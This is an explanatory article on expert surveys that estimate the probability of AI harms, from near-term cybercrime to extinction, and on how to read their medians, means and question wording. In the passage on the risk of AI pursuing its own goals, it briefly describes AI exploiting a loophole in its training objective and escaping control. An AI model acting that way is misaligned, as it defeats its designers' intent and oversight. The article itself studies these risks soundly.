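# Expert surveys as a starting point for estimating the probability of AI harms, and the limits of relying on authority

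## What is a survey of expert opinion on AI risk, and what can it be a baseline for?

In a survey of expert opinion on AI risk, AI researchers, forecasters or policy specialists state how likely they think AI is to cause harms such as fraud within the next few years or the extinction of humanity. One long-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. According to the group's *FAQ*, researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals answered almost the same questions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Journalists and campaigners quote the results, often as a single percentage.

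Most people who meet these percentages cannot check the technical arguments behind them. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported both warnings and the optimists' replies. The optimists argue that earlier fears about nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K bug mostly did not come true because people fixed problems as they arose, and that even a very capable AI would need humans to build things in the physical world. Some cynics add that AI companies advertise the danger to attract regulation that keeps out competitors. A reader without training in machine learning can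 follow each of these points but cannot tell which deserves the most weight.

Individual experts' estimates of the probability of AI "doom" cover nearly the whole scale, so choosing one expert to believe does not help much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, at below 0.01%, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio at 20% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. Part of the spread arises because some people use "doom" to mean extinction and others use it to mean a permanent loss of human power. In a survey, everyone in a defined group answers the same question, so the result does not depend on which expert a reader has heard.

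### Probability as a degree of belief

The percentages in these surveys are degrees of belief, which are numbers between 0 and 100% that express how confident a person is that something will happen. Someone who gives an event 10% is as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. An insurer can estimate the yearly chance of a flood by counting past floods, but there are no past cases of people building advanced AI from which to estimate its risks in the same way.

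Degrees of belief still have to obey the rules of probability. If several outcomes exclude one another and cover every case, their probabilities must sum to 100%. A broad event cannot be less probable than a narrower one inside it, so nobody can consistently give 5% to extinction this century and 3% to extinction at any time. But these rules cannot show that 10% was the wrong number for a single event. If no catastrophe comes, that is consistent with both 10% and 0.1%. Only a long record of forecasts can show whether the events a person gives 10% happen about one time in ten, a property that forecasters call calibration.

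Experts disagree about whether a numerical estimate of the risk is worth giving. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of deep learning, told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the risk, yet found a 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade not unreasonable. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60–80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said far too little is known for any estimate.

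AI Impacts answers that third group by arguing that policy already rests on guesses, because a government that rushes a technology, or regulates it carefully, has implicitly guessed at the benefits and harms. This is a good reason to ask the question, but it does not make the replies accurate, and the averages leave out people who decline to give a figure. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes the percentages from its panel of 272 experts as a summary of belief, not as calibrated real-world frequencies.

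### Why the median and the mean differ

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted from lowest to highest. The mean is their sum divided by their number. If nine researchers answer 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70%, the median is 5% and the mean is about 16.6%, more than three times as high. If the most worried researcher then changes 70% to 99%, the mean rises to almost 20% but the median stays at 5%. No answer can be below zero, but a few can be far above 5%, so extreme answers pull the mean up.

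For comparison with its own results, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers in ESPAI 2023 answered the general question about extinction or a similar loss of human power with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the 2024 round. Two writers who say that researchers put the risk at 5% and at 16% may therefore be citing the same survey. The median is closer to a typical respondent's view, while the mean also reflects how high the worried minority's estimates are. Because people like round numbers, the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a modest share of respondents move up to the next round number.

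### Which harm the number refers to

"AI risk" covers at least three classes of harm, and a probability estimated for one can't be applied to the others. The first is near-term harm from AI systems that exist now or that people expect within about five years, and it includes fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and job loss. The second is large catastrophe from any use of AI, whoever or whatever is at fault. Saeri and colleagues set the threshold at more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in damage, or civilisation-scale harm to things such as democratic norms. For example, a terrorist could cause such a catastrophe by designing a virus with the help of AI, even if the software works exactly as its user intends. The third is hostile superintelligence, in which an AI far more capable than humans pursues goals against human interests and nobody can control it.

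One person can hold very different views on these classes. Hubinger puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 10% but rates the risk from today's AI models as low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*.

Survey questions seldom mention hostile superintelligence explicitly. ESPAI respondents estimate the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who fears engineered pandemics and one who fears a machine that escapes control can both answer 10%. The panel of Saeri and colleagues came closer to separating these fears by rating 24 risks individually, with one category for people who use AI as a weapon and another for dangerous capabilities in the AI itself. But the second category covers misuse and accidents as well as AI with the wrong goals, and the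 researchers concede that an AI that helps make a bioweapon would plausibly fit both categories.

One partial exception is an October 2026 survey in which Cybernews asked 103 authors of AI papers how plausible it is that a self-improving AI will pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that about 30% chose "very plausible" and another third "somewhat plausible". The sample is small, and "very plausible" can't be compared with a numerical probability such as 10%.

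An ESPAI median for AI destroying or disempowering humanity by any route still puts an upper limit on the median estimate for a hostile superintelligence doing so. The second event is one case of the first, so a respondent whose answers are consistent cannot give it a higher probability. If half of the respondents give the broad event 10% or less, at least half must give the narrow one 10% or less. The median for the narrow event could then be anywhere from 0% to 10%. The same limit applies to extinction alone.

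Public restatements tend to lose these distinctions. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns against building superintelligence, described the ESPAI median as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all", as quoted in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). The survey question also covers futures in which people survive but are disempowered. Scher's figure sounds like Hubinger's, which was one person's estimate of the chance of extinction within ten years. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is far more alarming than a 10% chance of either extinction or disempowerment with no deadline.

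### Where the figures come from

In the early 1970s, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked British and American computer scientists about the risk of an eventual "takeover" by intelligent machines. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, recount this poll and report the first modern survey to put the question to several groups at once. In 2012 and 2013 they approached participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people approached, 170 replied. Respondents were asked to assume that machines would one day do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and to divide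 100% among five outcomes for humanity. On average they gave 31% to "bad" or "extremely bad" outcomes, including 18% to existential catastrophe.

That 31% is a mean, so it isn't directly comparable with ESPAI's medians. It also depends on the mix of groups that replied. Participants in the conferences on general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, gave existential catastrophe a probability of 24%, while the most cited authors gave it 8%.

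Surveys of paper authors avoid this choice of groups. For ESPAI 2023, the organisers wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone who had published in any of six venues and whose contact details they could find, and 15% took part. Such a survey measures what working researchers think, including many who have hardly considered the subject, but not whether people who write good papers also make good forecasts. It probably also underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less in those venues, as the organisers acknowledge in Portfolio's account.

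In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Saeri and colleagues used three rounds for their 2025 study. The method resolves disagreements that came only from misread definitions and shows which ones remain after discussion. The experts may still end up agreeing on something false.

Forecasting panels question the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts, the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a measured record of accurate predictions. Some of the questions can be settled within months or years, so the organisers can score the answers. They cannot score answers about extinction, and even forecasts about the arrival of human-level AI have little track record. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research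 organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

Polls of people who work on AI safety reach those who know the arguments for concern best. But many of them chose the work because they were already concerned, so a high figure from such a poll partly reflects why its respondents entered the field. A survey at Harvard gives an idea of how large the effect of self-selection can be. Before a public event on existential risk from AI, the audience's median answer to a question adapted from ESPAI fell in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap to self-selection, but also to altered wording, a different answer format and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

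Signed statements contain no estimate of the risk. In May 2023 Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a risk "on scale with nuclear war", but the signatories agreed only that reducing the risk should be a priority, not on how large it is. Someone could sign the statement whether they put the chance of extinction at 1% or 50%. The statement shows that eminent people take the danger seriously and will say so in public. That was much of its purpose, since its preamble expressed a wish to "open up discussion", as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted. It doesn't show how many others read the sentence and declined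 to sign.

### Baselines and the appeal to authority

A baseline is the probability a reader starts from before weighing the arguments and evidence for themselves. Someone who knows only that the median AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction or disempowerment at 5 or 10% can reasonably start with that figure, but should expect to revise it. They would have reason to lower it if they found a convincing argument that humans will keep control of advanced AI, or to raise it if they found evidence that safeguards fail as systems grow more capable.

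The fallacious appeal to authority starts from the same figure but treats it as final. Someone who argues "Leading researchers say 10%, so it is 10%" takes the experts' word as proof and ignores their reasons. Sceptics can make the same mistake. LeCun considers the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown, as TVW reports, but his standing doesn't settle the question either. One way to tell the two uses apart is that a person who treats the figure as a baseline can say what would change it. Philosophers who write about deference, which means adopting an expert's judgment without checking the reasons, disagree about how closely a reader should stick to the experts' figure.

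The people who run the surveys claim less for them than many people who quote them do. Müller and Bostrom wrote that their aim was to "gauge the perception" rather than to obtain well-founded predictions. AI Impacts recommends treating the answers as rough estimates that call for closer analysis. The group does claim that the answers refute the common reassurance that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction. That claim doesn't depend on the respondents' skill at forecasting, because a survey is direct evidence of what researchers believe, though only indirect evidence of what AI will do.

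Sarma and colleagues, writing about forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, advise planners not to base plans on any point estimate. Defence ministries prepare for grave and plausible contingencies without first agreeing on how probable they are, which is sensible for an institution that must cover many of them. But a private reader who wants to know how worried to be still needs a number, or at least a range, and the middle of more than a thousand answers is a safer starting point than the opinion of one expert who was recently in the news.

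## What do experts expect from AI harms in the next few years?

Readers can check forecasts about the next few years much sooner than forecasts about extinction. Two large surveys collected such forecasts in late 2025 and mid-2026. Saeri and colleagues, at MIT and the University of Queensland, asked their Delphi panel how much damage each of 24 AI risks would do by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs LEAP, asked its forecasters whether and when AI would cause a deadly or very costly event. Both panels expect serious harm, but their probabilities are hard to reconcile.

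### Who took part in the Delphi study

Panel members needed at least two years in a relevant job, for example at an AI laboratory, a government AI agency or a university, or at least three substantive publications on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues wrote to people in a database of conference attendees and authors, asked participants to nominate colleagues, published a self-nomination form, and approached others through professional networks. They could track responses only for people invited from the database or nominated by colleagues, and 163 of those 826 people (20%) completed the survey. The final panel of 272 came from 37 countries, and 214 of them finished all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

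About 45% of the panellists who named an employer worked at universities, and only 4% (nine people) worked at frontier AI companies. About 79% came from North America or Europe. The panel's entry rules favour people who work on AI risk, a narrower group than the machine-learning authors who answer ESPAI. The researchers warn that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be more worried than those who don't.

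The 24 risks come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They include facial recognition or medical software that works worse for some ethnic groups, fraud, loss of privacy, overreliance on chatbots, and AI that pursues its own goals. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so 163 people rated the lack of transparency in AI systems but only 34 rated environmental harm.

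### How the panel measured harm

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, according to how likely they thought each level was over the five years to late 2030. Putting 20 points on "catastrophic" meant giving that outcome a 20% probability. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, has published the full scale defining each level for ten kinds of harm. Three of the ten are shown here.

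| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and misinformation campaigns |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
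| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule |

The other seven kinds are toxic content, discrimination, violations of rights, loss of privacy, and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. A total surveillance state and a global breakdown of truth and trust both count as catastrophic. MIT FutureTech told experts that if a risk could do several kinds of harm, they should use the highest level that any of them reached. An expert could therefore call an outcome catastrophic even if nobody died.

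In a draft of the scale, "catastrophic" began at a loss of $10 billion. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion on the advice of six experts who tested the draft, because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than $10 billion a year. As a result, a loss of $50 billion now fits no level. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that outcomes on the same level may differ greatly in severity. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might belong with 100 million deaths rather than one million.

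Experts estimated the probability of harms under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they do now but add no further measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The researchers kept the second description short to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another a full set of new laws.

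### Which risks the panel rated highest

Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest average severity on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Risk | Experts who claimed relevant knowledge | Mean severity | Mean probability of catastrophe by late 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
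| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Power centralisation" means that power and wealth become concentrated among those who own powerful AI. "False information" covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread inadvertently, because deliberate disinformation is a separate risk on the list.

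The intervals show how much the averages might have differed with another sample of similar experts, not where the true probability probably lies. The table's ranking is also uncertain, because the top four risks differ by only 0.02 in mean severity and all five intervals overlap.

The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe under business as usual. Besides the five in the table, these include inequality and unemployment, governance failures (14%), and environmental harm. *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), from the trade news site PPC Land, puts the figure for environmental harm at 17%. Environmental harm is therefore more likely to be catastrophic than false information, though it is not among the five most severe risks. Mean severity depends on the probabilities of all five severity levels, so a risk that will almost certainly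 do moderate damage can rank above one with a larger chance of catastrophe.

With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm each had a probability of 12%, while inequality and unemployment and power centralisation each had 11%. Competitive dynamics fell furthest below 10%, from about 17% to 7%. No risk dropped below 5%. Panellists said the risk of power centralisation persisted because the companies that develop AI are also best placed to profit from it, and technical safeguards don't change that.

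The risk closest to hostile superintelligence is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". With mitigations, experts' estimate of its probability of catastrophe fell by eight percentage points, from about 17% to 9%. The 17% figure is level with competitive dynamics and higher than false information, but the risk did not rank in the top five by severity. The definition includes a system that exploits a loophole in its training objective and so does something its designers never wanted, even if the system is not superintelligent. The rating for the broader category of dangerous capabilities also reflects some of the worry about disobedient AI.

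Panellists disagreed sharply about this risk. One expected that by 2030 AI models could complete 40 to 80 hours' worth of engineering work without help, enough for sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. Others replied that AI has no goals of its own and only reproduces human values. Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks without precedent.

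All 272 experts also picked up to three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their own field. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (27% of experts), power centralisation (24%), and deliberate disinformation and surveillance (22%). Overreliance on AI ranked eighth by this measure but twentieth by severity. The researchers suggest that experts may notice risks outside their field when these are in the news, or may care about harms that the severity scale misses.

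The panel rated ordinary users and the general public as the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks, and general-purpose AI developers and governments as the most responsible for reducing them. It judged the information, finance and national security sectors to be the most exposed.

Neil Thompson, one of the study's leaders, said in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that a 10% risk of catastrophe would be intolerable in nuclear power or aviation. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because engineers use tests and the record of similar machines to estimate the chance that a reactor or an aircraft will fail, whereas the Delphi figures are averages of opinions.

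### What LEAP's forecasters expect

Each wave of LEAP's surveys covers a different group of subjects. Earlier waves covered robotics, the economy, security, AI research and the arrival of human-level AI. Participants give probabilities and explain them in writing. For many questions, they also give separate answers for two scenarios of AI progress up to 2030: slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute can compare these answers to estimate how much of the expected harm depends on the speed of progress.

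The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey wave (Wave 9) that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability that, before the end of 2050, AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. Fifty deaths is a low threshold, which a single airliner crash caused by faulty AI could pass.

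Assuming such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035. Multiplying these figures by each group's probability that the event happens by 2050 gives about 16% by 2031 and 31% by 2035 for experts, and about 18% and 35% for superforecasters. These results are approximate because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the individual forecasters' products.

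LEAP's forecasters named cyberattacks and AI-introduced errors in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, as the most likely causes. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, ahead of transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. Infrastructure failures and transport accidents can happen without a malicious person or an AI with goals of its own, so the forecasters expect ordinary malfunction to play a larger part than the Delphi panel's top five suggests.

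### Cybercrime and the harm already on record

Cybercrime is a useful test of these forecasts because the FBI publishes reported losses every year. Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. LEAP's experts forecast these reported losses for both speeds of AI progress.

| Year | Slow AI progress | Rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
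| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts expected losses in 2031 to be 52% higher if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. In the rapid case, they gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach at least $93 billion. Many forecasters expected deepfakes and automated, personalised messages to drive the increase, and those with the highest forecasts argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

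The experts evidently expect losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI progresses rapidly. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median forecast implies growth of about 22% a year if AI progress is rapid and about 14% if it is slow.

The FBI's figure shows that online crime is growing fast, but not how much of it is due to AI. It includes crimes that didn't involve AI and omits losses that victims never reported. MIT Sloan mentions an incident tracker, run by the same group as the Delphi study, that links the listed risks to more than 1,400 AI incidents. This count confirms that AI already causes many kinds of harm, but it gives trivial and serious incidents equal weight, and it can rise because more incidents are reported, even if no more occur.

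### Experts and the public

Members of the public in LEAP gave a major AI-driven event about half the probability that the experts did. This seems to conflict with opinion polls, in which the public is more worried than experts are. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* draws on a survey of 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and a separate survey of AI experts. All the experts were based in the United States, and 30 of them also gave long interviews, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025). According to a summary by the news site FingerLakes1.com, *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), 51% of the public and 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited about AI, while 17% of the public and 56% of the experts expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years.

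The two results are compatible because the questions differ. Someone who expects AI to cure diseases can be more excited than concerned and still see a 62% chance of it causing a disaster that kills 50 people. Another person may dislike what AI is doing to jobs and schools without expecting any single large accident. A poll about concern is therefore a poor substitute for a forecast, and an expert's optimism about AI as a whole is not evidence that they think serious accidents are unlikely.

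Experts and the public both told Pew Research Center that they worried government regulation of AI would fall short, and both wanted more personal control over AI. The Delphi panel expressed a similar worry when it gave a 14% probability to a catastrophe through failures of governance, although Pew's respondents were thinking of the United States and the panel was thinking of the whole world.

### Do the forecasts fit together?

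If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% (1 − 0.9^18). The five risks with the highest severity would alone give 63%. Saeri and colleagues did not ask their panel for the probability of at least one catastrophe, and they warn readers not to infer a high one from the individual figures, since catastrophes with common causes tend to occur together or not at all.

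Common causes can greatly reduce the chance of at least one catastrophe. Suppose that AI progress has a 50% chance of being rapid, and that each of the 18 risks has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if progress is rapid and no chance otherwise. Each risk still has an overall probability of 10%, but the chance of at least one catastrophe falls from 85% to 49%.

The chance of at least one catastrophe is at least as high as the chance of the most likely one, however much the risks overlap. For the Delphi panel, that minimum is 21.5%, the figure for dangerous capabilities. (The rule is exact for one person's probabilities but only approximate here, because different experts rated different risks.) The total would be as low as 21.5% only if the other catastrophes never happened without one from dangerous capabilities. That is nearly believable for weapons and cyberattacks, which overlap with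 dangerous capabilities by definition, but hardly for environmental damage from data centres. If dangerous capabilities and environmental harm are independent, those two risks alone bring the total to 35%.

The LEAP experts' figure is about 16% by 2031, for an event that should be more likely because its threshold for deaths is 50 instead of a million, while its threshold for damage is the same $100 billion. The Forecasting Research Institute may have meant the one-in-four chance by 2031 as an outright probability, not one that assumes the event happens, which would make the experts' figure 25%. Even 25% would fit the Delphi results only if nearly all of the Delphi catastrophes happened together.

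Intangible harms explain part of the difference. A total surveillance state would be a catastrophe on the Delphi scale, but it need not involve 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so it could fall outside LEAP's question. But LEAP's forecasts about democracy suggest that its experts would not give political catastrophes a high probability either. They expect about two of the world's ten largest economies to be authoritarian in 2040, as now. The median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight large democracies will also become authoritarian by then, but only if AI progress is rapid. The top of the Delphi scale requires democracy to collapse worldwide, or authoritarian rule to become permanent, by 2030. If the Delphi panel had such outcomes in mind when it gave power centralisation an 18% probability, the two panels disagree about politics as well as about accidents.

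A difference between the questions probably matters more. LEAP asked about an event, while the Delphi panel estimated the harm from each risk over five years, which allowed experts to add up many small losses. One panellist doubted that modest measures could keep the cost of discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year. Five years at that rate would total $100 billion, enough to count as catastrophic without any single disaster. Similarly, if fraud losses reported to the FBI stayed at their 2025 level, they would total about $105 billion over five years in the United States alone, and would count as catastrophic if AI were responsible for nearly all of them. On this reading, the two panels contradict each other much less, but "catastrophic" then includes steady losses across the world economy, and a Delphi percentage does not necessarily refer to a million deaths.

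The Delphi figures also apply only if nobody takes new measures, whereas LEAP's forecasters could expect some when they estimated the chance of a major event. The median LEAP expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, though too late for this to count as restricting their release. With pragmatic mitigations, the highest Delphi probability falls to 12%, below LEAP's 16%. The two panels' estimates would therefore be closer in a world between the two Delphi scenarios, but the remaining risks would still not overlap completely.

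The choice of respondents can explain why one panel is more worried than another. The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, partly volunteers, and each rated the dangers they had studied. Their published figures are also means, which a worried minority can pull up, whereas LEAP's are medians. But specialists are not always more worried than practised forecasters. In LEAP, the superforecasters gave a major event a higher probability than the experts did. The choice of respondents also doesn't explain why the Delphi panel gave all 24 risks, even exposure to toxic content, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe with mitigations in place. Some experts may have been reluctant to leave catastrophe, the last of five answer boxes, empty.

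LEAP's figure of about 16%, or 25% on the less likely reading, is the better baseline for the probability of a serious AI-driven event by 2031. It refers to deaths and damage that outsiders can count, it comes from medians, and forecasters with a measured record support it. The Delphi results are more useful for comparing risks than for judging how probable any one of them is. They give good reason to take AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks more seriously than inadvertent falsehoods, and to expect ordinary safety measures to help more against a reckless race between companies than against inequality.

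## What chance do experts give to extinction or loss of control?

Most groups of experts think AI is much less likely to wipe out humanity or permanently take away its power than to cause a disaster that kills 50 people or costs $100 billion. They also disagree far more about the probability of these worse outcomes. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters in 2022 and 25% among leaders in AI safety in 2026, which is more than sixty times higher. The superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction alone, while the safety leaders included a permanent loss of human power, but that probably explains only part of the gap.

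### Who answers ESPAI, and what they answer

For the 2016 and 2022 rounds of ESPAI, AI Impacts invited researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2023 it added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that respondents from the old and new venues held similar opinions, so the change should not distort comparisons between rounds much.

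The organisers write to each author individually. Their 2023 invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that researchers worried about it would have no special reason to take part. They paid respondents $50 each, announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders, which helps bring in people with no particular interest in the subject. AI Impacts also asked test respondents to think aloud while they answered, and reworded questions that these people misunderstood.

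For the latest round, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in the six venues in 2023. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people (10%) replied in December 2024, and that 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The results appeared in September 2026, 21 months after the replies.

Each respondent meets the subject of extinction twice. One question tells them to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Another question, near the end, asks directly for the probability of extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. It has three versions:

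- The general version concerns "future AI advances" and sets no deadline. About half of the respondents received it in 2023.
- Another version is the same except that the outcome must occur within 100 years.
- The control version asks for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" will cause the outcome, again with no deadline.

According to AI Impacts, 95% or more of respondents in 2023 answered some version of each question. Because the survey assigns versions at random, each version goes to only some respondents, but some critics took the small number of answers to one version to mean that most respondents had skipped the subject.

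### The results from 2016 to 2024

The 352 respondents in 2016 answered only the question about five outcomes. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives median probabilities of 5% for "extremely bad", 10% for "on balance bad", 20% for "neutral", 25% for "on balance good" and 20% for "extremely good". Each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%, but the medians add up to 80% because the median answers for different outcomes come from different people. The 5% is not a probability of extinction, because respondents could count other terrible outcomes as "extremely bad".

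The median answer to the general version of the direct question was 5% in both 2022 and 2023. Respondents in 2023 disagreed very widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The version with a 100-year limit also had a median of 5%, and its mean was 14.4%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* wrongly reports that mean as the risk of extinction alone.

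A researcher's general optimism about AI is a poor guide to their estimate of the worst case. Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

In 2024 the median for the general version rose to 10%, with a mean of 18.3%. AI Impacts also combined the answers that 1,489 people gave to all three versions. Portfolio reports that the combined mean was 18.2%, with 51% of respondents giving a probability of at least 10% and 26% giving at least 25%.

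The other figures show a smaller change over the year than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean for the general version rose by only about two percentage points, from 16.2% to 18.3%. In the combined answers, the median only just reaches 10%, because 49% of respondents gave less. In 2023 the share who gave at least 10% was already between 38% and 51%, depending on the question, so it grew by at most 13 percentage points, if it grew at all.

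Over the same period, the year by which researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance moved from 2047 to 2042. An earlier date does not by itself make extinction or loss of control more likely when the estimate has no deadline, but it leaves less time to learn how to control such systems, and some respondents may have raised their estimates for that reason.

The combined answers also show that much of the average comes from a worried minority. If the 49% of respondents who gave less than 10% averaged 3%, and the 25% who gave between 10% and 25% averaged 13%, the remaining 26% would have to average about 52%, or roughly even odds, to produce the reported mean.

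### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was set up to find out whether debate would reduce such disagreements. It ran from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues described the results in their 2023 report *Forecasting Existential Risks*.

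Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, moved into mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. They could revise their forecasts at every stage, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasive explanations. Extinction meant that the world's population fell below 5,000. A catastrophe meant that more than 10% of humanity died within five years.

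The median AI expert gave a 3% probability to extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe caused by AI, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Kauk calls the difference between the groups roughly an order of magnitude, which is closer to the gap for extinction (about eight times) than to the gap for catastrophe (between five and six times).

The experts and superforecasters disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and are fairly close on whether one would lead to extinction. Dividing each group's median probability of extinction by its median probability of catastrophe gives the chance that AI would go on to cause extinction if it killed a tenth of humanity. That chance is about 25% for the experts and 18% for the superforecasters. These figures are approximations, because the median of a ratio can differ from the ratio of two medians.

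Both groups rated AI as the most likely cause of human extinction this century. The superforecasters gave extinction from any cause a 1% chance, and AI accounted for more than a third of that. Each group read the other's arguments, but months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between their forecasts, so unfamiliarity with the other side's case probably doesn't explain it. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so neither group's forecasts reflect what AI systems have done since.

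### LEAP's forecasts for slow and rapid progress

In May and June 2026, LEAP's forecasters estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills about a tenth of humanity. If AI progress up to 2030 is slow, their median forecast is 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, the medians are 1%, 5% and 10%.

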